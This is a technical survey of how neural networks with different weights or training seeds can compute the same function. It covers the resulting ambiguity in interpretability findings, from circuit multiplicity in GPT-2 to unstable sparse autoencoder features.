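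D'Amour and colleagues extended the BERT experiment by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected which shortcuts the models used.

Some differences between runs are only noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. Differences this small are weak evidence that one run is better than another, but noise on this scale can't explain a range from 0% to 66.2%.

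#### Prompts outside the training distribution

Nelson and colleagues credit Reizinger and colleagues (2024) with showing that near-zero KL divergence can leave properties besides a language model's representations undetermined, including how the model extends a rule to unfamiliar prompts.

Suppose every training text consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Two models can match this distribution exactly and still respond differently to a prompt that starts with b. One might continue until the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and the other might stop immediately. The KL divergence on the training distribution is zero because no training text starts with b. If a tiny fraction did, the average divergence could still be close to zero.

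### Language models trained from different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It found that training was generally very consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the KL divergence between runs from five of these seeds throughout training. At first, all the models assigned nearly equal probability to every token. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions became more alike as they learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions moved apart. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had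 started.

The loss kept falling even while the runs' predictions diverged. This can happen if, for example, the true probability is 0.5 and two models that both predicted 0.3 move to 0.4 and 0.6. Both are then more accurate, but they no longer agree.

By the end of training, the models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had before training. Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they tested whether models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They didn't test for shortcuts that fail outside the training distribution, so their results don't show whether larger models still vary as much as the BERT runs did.

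Divergence between runs can also be a sign of failed training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the final 410-million-parameter models and finds that two diverge much more from the rest than the others do from one another. Both had loss spikes during training.

Networks with similar losses can still differ usefully in their predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds, but combining the predictions of several runs still lowered the loss. Log-loss is convex in both the probabilities and the logits, so averaging either one can beat the models' average loss only if their predictions differ, which means the runs must have learned different functions.

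### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. Researchers often study this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that networks learn for this task.

In the clock method, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. For numbers that wrap around at p, the logit for answer c is proportional to

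cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p

where k is a whole number called the frequency. This is largest when c is the correct answer.

In the pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction 210°, and doubling this angle gives 420° again. The logit is then proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

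The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but only 0.26 for 8 and 3, which are nearly opposite. For exactly opposite numbers the distance is zero, so the midpoint contains no information about the sum. Networks can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may not be at another.

The method a network learns changes sharply with its width and the strength of its attention. Some networks use several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel, and others use more complicated methods.

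*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both methods are versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. In a network, neurons with the same frequency provide something like one remainder, and several frequencies together determine the answer. With p = 59 and frequency 15, the pattern repeats about every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4.

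*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) groups the neurons of a clock network and a pizza network by frequency, and finds that the groups contribute to the logits in similar patterns. This supports the idea that the networks share a scheme for combining partial information. But their formulas still differ, because only the pizza logits depend on a − b. Two such networks can give the same answers with different confidence, in which case they compute different conditional distributions.

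### Convergence across large models

Huh and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim, which they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between models of text and models of images. One reason they give is that the more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations suit them all. They also expect larger models to be better at finding a shared solution, and training to favour simple solutions.

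Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models using pictures and their captions. They checked whether examples that were close neighbours in one model's representation were also close neighbours in the other's. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They left open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects real differences.

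Other results also suggest that separately trained networks converge. Probes can transfer between Qwen and Mistral after alignment, and the predictions of larger Pythia models reconverge faster than those of smaller ones. The Pythia comparison uses models with the same architecture and training data, so it doesn't test convergence between different kinds of model.

A theorem by Nelson and colleagues gives one condition under which representations before the last layer must agree. Suppose two training runs produce the same outputs, and the layers after some point change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, whether by stretching or shrinking them. The representations at that point then match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

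ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. The idea is that the later layers nearly preserve distances, so if the outputs agree, the distances between internal vectors must nearly agree too. Two sets of points with the same distances between them can differ only by a rigid movement.

The bound weakens quickly as L grows. With L = 0.01 the square root is 0.14, and with L = 0.1 it is 0.46. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is difficult to test, though some common training techniques push networks towards it. Layers that map very different internal vectors to almost the same output violate the condition, so the theorem does not rule out cases like the two skull networks.

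## What can be read from weights that are not unique

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers usually have one particular network to study, and their evidence is its weights and activations, many of which could have been different without changing any prediction.

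### The argument from equivalent networks

This redundancy suggests a general objection to reading meaning into weights:

1. Networks A and B have different weights but compute the same function.
2. Some claim is true of A's weights and false of B's.
3. A claim about the function alone is either true of both networks or false of both.
4. The claim is therefore not about the function alone.

The argument is valid, and the known symmetries supply the pairs of networks for premise 1. We still need to check premise 2 for each kind of claim. A claim is coordinate-dependent if a symmetry can change whether it is true, and coordinate-independent otherwise.

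Two networks that compute the same function can compute very different ones after the smallest weight in each is set to zero, so the common assumption that small weights are unimportant is unreliable. In the earlier two-neuron ReLU classifier, the smallest weight in magnitude is −0.5, the outgoing weight of the second neuron. Setting it to zero raises the logit at the input (2, 1) from 2 to 3 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.95. In the equivalent network with swapped and rescaled neurons, the smallest weight is 0.25, and it belongs to the other neuron. Setting that weight to zero lowers the logit at the same input to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

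Single entries of a query matrix are even less informative. Suppose a head has width 2 and the rows of W_Q are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first query coordinate doesn't depend on the second input coordinate. Rotating the queries and keys by 45 degrees leaves every attention score the same but changes the first row to (0.71, −0.71), so the first query coordinate now depends equally on both inputs. Rotary position encoding doesn't prevent this, because it still allows a fixed rotation within each pair of coordinates.

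### Sharpness under rescaling

Researchers have long conjectured that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) applied the argument from equivalent networks to this conjecture in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Rescaling a ReLU layer by α preserves the function, but it divides the curvature with respect to the incoming weights by α² and multiplies that for the outgoing weights by α². They prove that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent setting of the weights whose largest curvature is as large as we like.

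In the two-weight network with a true product of 6, the steepest curvature is k(a² + b²), where k is the same for all settings with that product. The curvature is lowest, at 12k, when both weights are √6, and it rises as the weights become more unequal, reaching about 3,600k at (0.1, 60).

Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature doesn't help. Dinh and colleagues prove that if neither layer's weights are all zero at a minimum, the connected region around it where the loss is nearly the same has infinite volume, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure. In the two-weight network, for example, the strip between the curves ab = 5.9 and ab = 6.1 gets thinner as a grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite.

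Flatness may still correlate with generalisation among the minima that training finds. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes earlier work in which smaller training batches led to both flatter minima and better generalisation. Ordinary training doesn't rescale layers by a factor of 60, so sharpness could be a useful sign of how well a run generalised. But sharpness can't by itself explain why a function generalises, because the same function can have any sharpness above some lower bound.

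One remedy is to measure flatness in quantities that rescaling doesn't change. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights w₃ and w₄. The products along the four paths through it are

v₁ = w₁w₃, v₂ = w₁w₄, v₃ = w₂w₃, v₄ = w₂w₄

Since v₄ = v₂v₃/v₁, the products v₁, v₂ and v₃ determine v₄ when v₁ is not zero. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) defines flatness using a sufficient subset of such products. This removes the dependence on rescaling, but choosing a subset is still a choice of coordinates, and the curvature with respect to v₁, v₂ and v₃ generally differs from the curvature with respect to v₁, v₂ and v₄. The learning coefficient does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but only because it does not measure how large the curvature is.

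### A trained network is a particular object

The main reply to the argument is that its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Two programs can sort every list correctly, one by merging sorted halves and the other by swapping neighbours. The method is a fact about the program rather than the sorting function, and a programmer who wants to modify the program needs to know it. Similarly, an equivalent network doesn't alter a trained network's activations or what happens when someone changes them.

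An example from Shalizi's *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) helps show how far this reply applies. Suppose unit 37 of a network represents the face of someone called Nonna Anna. Shalizi accepts that we can say so about this network, but adds that in completely equivalent networks no single unit represents the face, so finding it in one unit is a matter of chance. The table applies the reply to five claims about the unit.

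| Claim | Do equivalent networks undermine it? |
|---|---|
| Unit 37 of this network responds only to Nonna Anna's face | No |
| Setting unit 37 to zero stops this network from recognising her | No |
| Unit 37 of any equivalent network responds to her face | Yes, because units can change places |
| Some unit of any equivalent network of this design responds to her face | It depends on the layer |
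| Recognising her requires a unit for her face | Yes, if even one equivalent network lacks such a unit |

The fourth claim is false for a linear layer, because a rotation can spread the value of one unit over many. It is true for almost all networks with one hidden layer of tanh or ReLU neurons, since by the completeness theorems their only symmetries are reordering and either sign flips (for tanh) or positive rescaling (for ReLU). Shalizi's objection explicitly applies only if networks have something like the rotation symmetry, which these layers lack. Whether a face unit appears can still depend on luck in training. Another run might reach nearly the same function without one, just as the two skull networks produced the same picture with very different neurons.

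The reply holds for claims about how changing a network affects what it does, but not for shortcuts used to predict those effects. In the two-neuron classifier, removing a given neuron has the same effect in both versions of the network, but the rule about small weights selects a different neuron in each. Similarly, high sharpness can correctly indicate that rounding these particular weights will damage the network, but it doesn't show that the network computes a poor function.

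### Quantities that survive a change of coordinates

Many claims that depend on the choice of coordinates can be restated so that they don't. For example, in an attention head without rotary encoding, a researcher can study the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V instead of the four separate matrices, because a change of basis inside the head cancels in both products.

Even the products change if we rotate the residual stream by R, which turns W_QᵀW_K into R·W_QᵀW_K·Rᵀ. Suppose the product has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the head seems to use only the first coordinate of the stream. After a 45-degree rotation, all four entries are 1. The singular values are 2 and 0 in both cases, so the head still compares tokens along a single direction.

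| Quantity | Change of basis inside the head | Rotation of the residual stream | Moving normalisation scales into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry of W_Q | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Entries of W_QᵀW_K | Stay the same | Change | Change |
| Singular values of W_QᵀW_K | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| Score between two tokens in a given text | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

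With rotary encoding, each distance Δ between tokens has its own product, W_QᵀR_Δ W_K. Even the products may not be unique if what the network has learned is redundant. For example, if two heads always attend to the same tokens with the same weights, only the sum of their value-output products affects the model, and how that sum is divided between the heads is arbitrary.

### Privileged bases

A layer has a privileged basis if something singles out its coordinate axes from other directions. Element-wise activation functions do this in the hidden layer of an MLP. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). ReLU therefore treats the neuron axes differently from other axes, which is a reason to look at individual neurons. But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that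 each neuron has a single meaning, and many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

The architecture of a transformer doesn't favor any basis for the residual stream, because a rotation of the stream could be offset by changing the matrices through which the blocks read from it and write to it. Yet Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as those in any other coordinate. This would be unexpected if the axes were arbitrary, because a feature would then typically lie in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates.

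In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined whether individual coordinates stand out in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had absolute values above 6. They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It should be about 3 if features point in random directions, and much higher if a few coordinates dominate. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation.

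They tested several possible causes:

- Standard layer normalisation treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that doesn't left the large coordinates in place.
- Computers round numbers coordinate by coordinate. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, so its predictions didn't depend on the original axes.
- They trained one model with a fixed rotation between the stream and all its layers. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the large coordinates reappeared in the basis that the layers used for their computations.
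- They trained another model with a different rotation at each point where a layer reads or writes. The large coordinates almost disappeared, and the model performed as well as the original.

Transformers therefore don't need these special axes, but ordinary training produces them. The main suspected cause is Adam, a popular training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so it treats the stored coordinates differently from their rotations. Elhage and colleagues did not rule out every other cause. A claim about one coordinate of the residual stream can thus be true and useful for a particular model, but it reflects how the model was trained rather than what function it computes.

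### Removing redundant directions

A more ambitious approach is to find a description that comes out the same whichever equivalent weights we start from. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such a description is likely to be easier to interpret. They go beyond the known symmetries and identify three kinds of redundancy that depend on the network and its data:

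- The vectors entering a layer may not span the whole space, so weights that act on the missing directions have no effect.
- Later layers may ignore some directions, so weights that write to them have no effect.
- Several ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same examples. Because they act like a linear layer on those examples, we can mix them and undo the mixing in the next layer.

For example, three synchronised neurons allow nine independent changes, compared with the three rescalings that ReLU neurons always have.

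To measure how much redundancy a network has, Bushnaq and colleagues define a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between its original outputs and its outputs with altered weights. They then calculate an effective number of parameters, which is twice a version of the learning coefficient measured at a chosen tolerance. This number depends on the tolerance. For example, if a single weight w adds 0.01w² + w⁴ to the loss, the fourth power dominates at tolerances far above 0.0001 and w counts as half a parameter, while at much smaller tolerances it counts as a whole one. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance to the researcher, and suggest that the variation between training seeds could be a guide. The behavioural loss compares outputs only on the training inputs, so it can miss differences on other inputs.

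Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into a practical method. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Find the directions in which the activations vary, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Measure how the next layer's features respond to small changes in each remaining direction, for every example.
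3. Rotate the axes to match the singular vectors of these responses, drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by their effect.

Step 1 removes the effect of any invertible linear change of coordinates except a rotation or reflection, and step 3 settles the rotation, so the result doesn't depend on the original coordinates, apart from signs, ties and the cutoffs. This doesn't guarantee that the new axes mean anything. Compared with ordinary principal components, the method produced sparser interactions in an image classifier and isolated more relevant features in a modular addition network. In two small language models, the interactions remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret, possibly because the method assumes no more features than dimensions and language models may store more.

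### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the full list of weights as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is as long as θ and can involve many neurons and layers. The components should add up to θ, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low-rank matrices in few layers. Adding up to θ is a stricter requirement than reproducing the network's behaviour, because other weights could also reproduce it. This is therefore a method for studying a particular network.

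One method uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a network's weights matters for a given input. It trains the most important components to reproduce the network's output without the others, and penalises large singular values to keep the components simple.

The method was tested on small networks whose mechanisms were known. One network compressed five input features into two hidden numbers, then reconstructed them. Each column of its weight matrix handles one feature, so the correct decomposition has five components. A singular value decomposition could find at most two. The method recovered the directions of the columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components were about 11% too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. Some components also contained part of a second function,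 and this happened more often when the neurons were divided between two layers.

The method needed careful tuning and a lot of memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product uvᵀ of two vectors. A small network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. The method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so it can remove a piece with g = 0 partly or completely but must leave one with g = 1 alone. Training minimises the sum of

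- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces,
- the change in the output when random numbers multiply the pieces, in all layers at once and in one layer at a time, and
- a penalty on the importances, which pushes them towards 0.

This recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier test networks and in two harder ones that the original method struggled with.

If the pieces add up exactly to the weights, this objective doesn't depend on the coordinates inside a head. Changing W_Q to MW_Q changes each of its pieces from uvᵀ to (Mu)vᵀ, which still has rank one. With the matching change to W_K, removing the same pieces has the same effect on the output. The singular-value penalty in the original method does depend on the coordinates, because doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes the singular values. Both methods depend on how the computation is divided between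 layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may assign a different complexity to the same computation if it is spread over several layers instead of one.

#### From toy networks to a language model

Random removals can miss combinations that do a lot of damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5, so both should count as important.

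Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table. For each training example, we could invent a component that reproduces the right output by itself and call it important only for that example, then add one final component to make the total equal the original weights. These components would fit the data perfectly but explain nothing about the network. They fail the requirement because leaving some of the other components in place would disrupt the output.

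The new method also penalises pieces that are important for many inputs. Limiting the rank isn't enough to separate two unrelated pieces uvᵀ and uwᵀ, because their sum u(v + w)ᵀ also has rank one. The full objective has five terms, which cover random removals, adversarial removals, the number of important pieces, how often each is important, and the part of the weights that the pieces leave out.

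On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 pieces in total, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. The table shows how well the pieces reproduced the model.

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Pieces removed at random according to importance | 2.84 |
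| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 brings the loss back to where the original model was after about 12% of its training. The pieces that the method classifies as unimportant therefore account for some of what the model learned.

In attention layers, the pieces often involved several heads, so they didn't simply follow the architecture's divisions. One piece in an MLP was important when the model completed emoticons. Changing it by hand made the model predict "o" as the next character, which supports the claim that the piece affects this particular network's predictions. But the researchers chose this case because it looked easy, and fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

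#### Choices that remain

These methods replace the choice of coordinates with other choices. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece is. The weights of the five terms, the importance threshold and the rule for grouping pieces into larger components all affect the result.

It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are very important. But complete robustness may not be desirable, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from many unused pieces into a large effect.

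Different seeds also gave different decompositions of the same network. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each rank-one piece with the most similar piece from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Taken separately, the vectors u and v matched better, at 0.48 and 0.52. Transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers, reached 0.81 with their usual training. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, because every run could share the same bias. Bushnaq and colleagues also think it quite possible that a single network has many equally faithful decompositions, so more than one of the differing results could be right.

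## Whether one network has one mechanistic explanation

When researchers study one trained network with known, fixed weights, it does not matter that other weights could give the same predictions. The usual tests may still accept several explanations of that network that contradict each other.

### Two tests of an explanation

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from its steps to the parts of the network that carry them out. Researchers can look for either one first, and each order has its own test.

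Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. They test the circuit by running it without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the proportion of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm computes OR and AND, then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. To test whether certain neurons hold the value of AND, we run the network on the inputs (1, 1), record those neurons' values, and insert them into a run on (1, 0). In the algorithm, the same swap leaves OR at 1 and changes AND from 0 to 1, so the output changes from 1 to 0. If the neurons hold the value of AND, the network's output should also change to 0. The interchange-intervention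 accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied both tests to networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 with zero error. For each, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off above which the neuron's value counts as 1. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

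They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. A mapping is minimal if it doesn't just restate another one less completely. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not identify the algorithm or its location.

The totals overstate how much some of these explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a circuit in another XOR network, and these use only six sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs assign the same 0s and 1s on every input. For example, a neuron is the OR of two earlier neurons in one interpretation and a copy of the first in another. These gates differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. That never happens, because the first is 0 only when both network inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only when both are 0.

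Interpretations with different cut-offs attribute different functions to the same neuron. The neuron's value is lowest when both inputs are 1, intermediate when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. With a cut-off of 0.777, it computes "not both", and the output neuron completes the XOR calculation. With a cut-off of 0.987, it already computes XOR. A description that allowed three values could include both interpretations, so part of the conflict comes from describing the network in binary logic.

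When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

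Training a network of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond that. This may be because each task leaves fewer spare neurons for the others.

The main limitation is that the experiments used toy networks. A language model is much larger, which might allow more explanations, but it also performs many more tasks, which might allow fewer. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger. The most realistic network tested distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

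### Different circuits for one task in language models

Language models have too many possible circuits to list, but researchers can still look for two that both pass the tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their main task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. They represented the model as a graph with about 32,500 edges, each of which carries one component's output to another. They then searched for a small set of edges that could perform the task alone, and repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

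This produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both got every example right, but they shared just 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starts had only 20 edges in common.

The test was lenient because a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues then required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every token instead, which leaves less freedom in choosing a circuit. The lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 6% to 34%.

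Some circuits that look different may do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the model has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits using common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures of the two. In Pythia-1.4B, three circuits extracted using tokens of similar frequency shared only 21–27% of their edges, but each was as accurate on the others' test data as on its own.

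In the four larger models, keeping edges found in at least three of the five token conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only edges found in all five. Repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that most runs select can therefore give a more stable result. Requiring edges to appear in every run can remove too many, as in Pythia-1.4B, where the edges found in all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. So the tiny intersection of the 20 GPT-2 circuits doesn't show that most of those circuits lack a common core.

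#### All the subsets of twelve neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an example in which Qwen3-32B had to name the killer of the main character's father in *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the main character. This shows that the group matters, but not whether every neuron in it matters or whether removing other neurons could change the answer in the same way.

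*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated these questions with groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, using similar two-step questions and three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz recorded the neurons' values while the model answered the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), then inserted them while it answered the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for most questions, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

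Usually a few neurons were enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Many questions had two sufficient subsets with no neurons in common. Of the questions where the full group changed the answer, this was true for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Two such subsets may be parts of one mechanism. The neurons' effects approximately added up, so whether a subset was sufficient depended largely on the right answer's lead, meaning how far its logit was above the intermediate answer's. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers this lead by 0.5. If the lead starts at 2, any five neurons can change the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do so. If it starts at 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Consistent with this, separate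 sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the result is exploratory.

Another experiment showed that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks and still be misleading. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected group had a similar effect on new questions. But giving these neurons the values they had for other capital questions barely changed the lead. Their values were nearly constant across questions, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed for all the answers.

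The models were small, with at most 11 questions each in the two-step experiment. The search covered only subsets of the 12 selected neurons, so a group that looks unique within those 12 could have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

#### How analysis choices change the reported circuit

Researchers who use the same software on the same model can still make different reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven of these choices for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, including how to score each edge, what to substitute for a removed component's output, how to measure success, and how large the circuit could be. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

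Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their edges.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by layer, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the analysis found some real information about location, but not enough for two analysts to be confident of agreeing. Even when the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, was fixed, the original statements still differed 59.4% of the time.

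Mahale also argues that these circuits aren't interchangeable, unlike those in the copying study. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. But many circuits performed badly. A third had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the worst circuit size was about 51%, close to guessing. Disagreement between circuits like these is evidence that the procedure is unreliable, not that GPT-2 has several good mechanisms for the task. The study also covers only one model and one task.

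### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Another approach starts with the vectors inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write each of these vectors x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and most of the f's are zero for any given input. Researchers call each direction a feature and the list of directions a dictionary, and they try to describe what each feature responds to. If a network had a single natural set of features, autoencoders trained on the same vectors with different random seeds should find the same features, though possibly in a different order.

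*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement than this. The paper paired features from two training runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their directions and the vectors that detect them. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B and 42% for Pythia-160M. Unmatched features often still had good descriptions, so a feature can be understandable even if another run wouldn't find it.

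In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if two other runs both contained a similar direction. The table includes their results for three limits on how many features can be active at once.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Active at once | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
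| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | – | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | – | 42% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | 64% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 128 | 56% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | 3% |

In the last row, only 21% of the features were active often enough to analyse, and only about 16% of those were stable.

The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and use different criteria. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, on which the same pair of dictionaries can score quite differently: the average similarity of each feature to its closest match, the proportion of features with a match above 0.7, and a stricter proportion that counts only features whose detecting vectors also match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an agreement score of 0.80 for language-model activations,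 but this is an average correlation, not a proportion of shared features.

Dictionary size has a large effect under a single criterion. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the proportion of features with a match in another run was 91.8% for a dictionary of 512, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. (The largest autoencoder also allowed twice as many active features.)

#### Stable and unstable features

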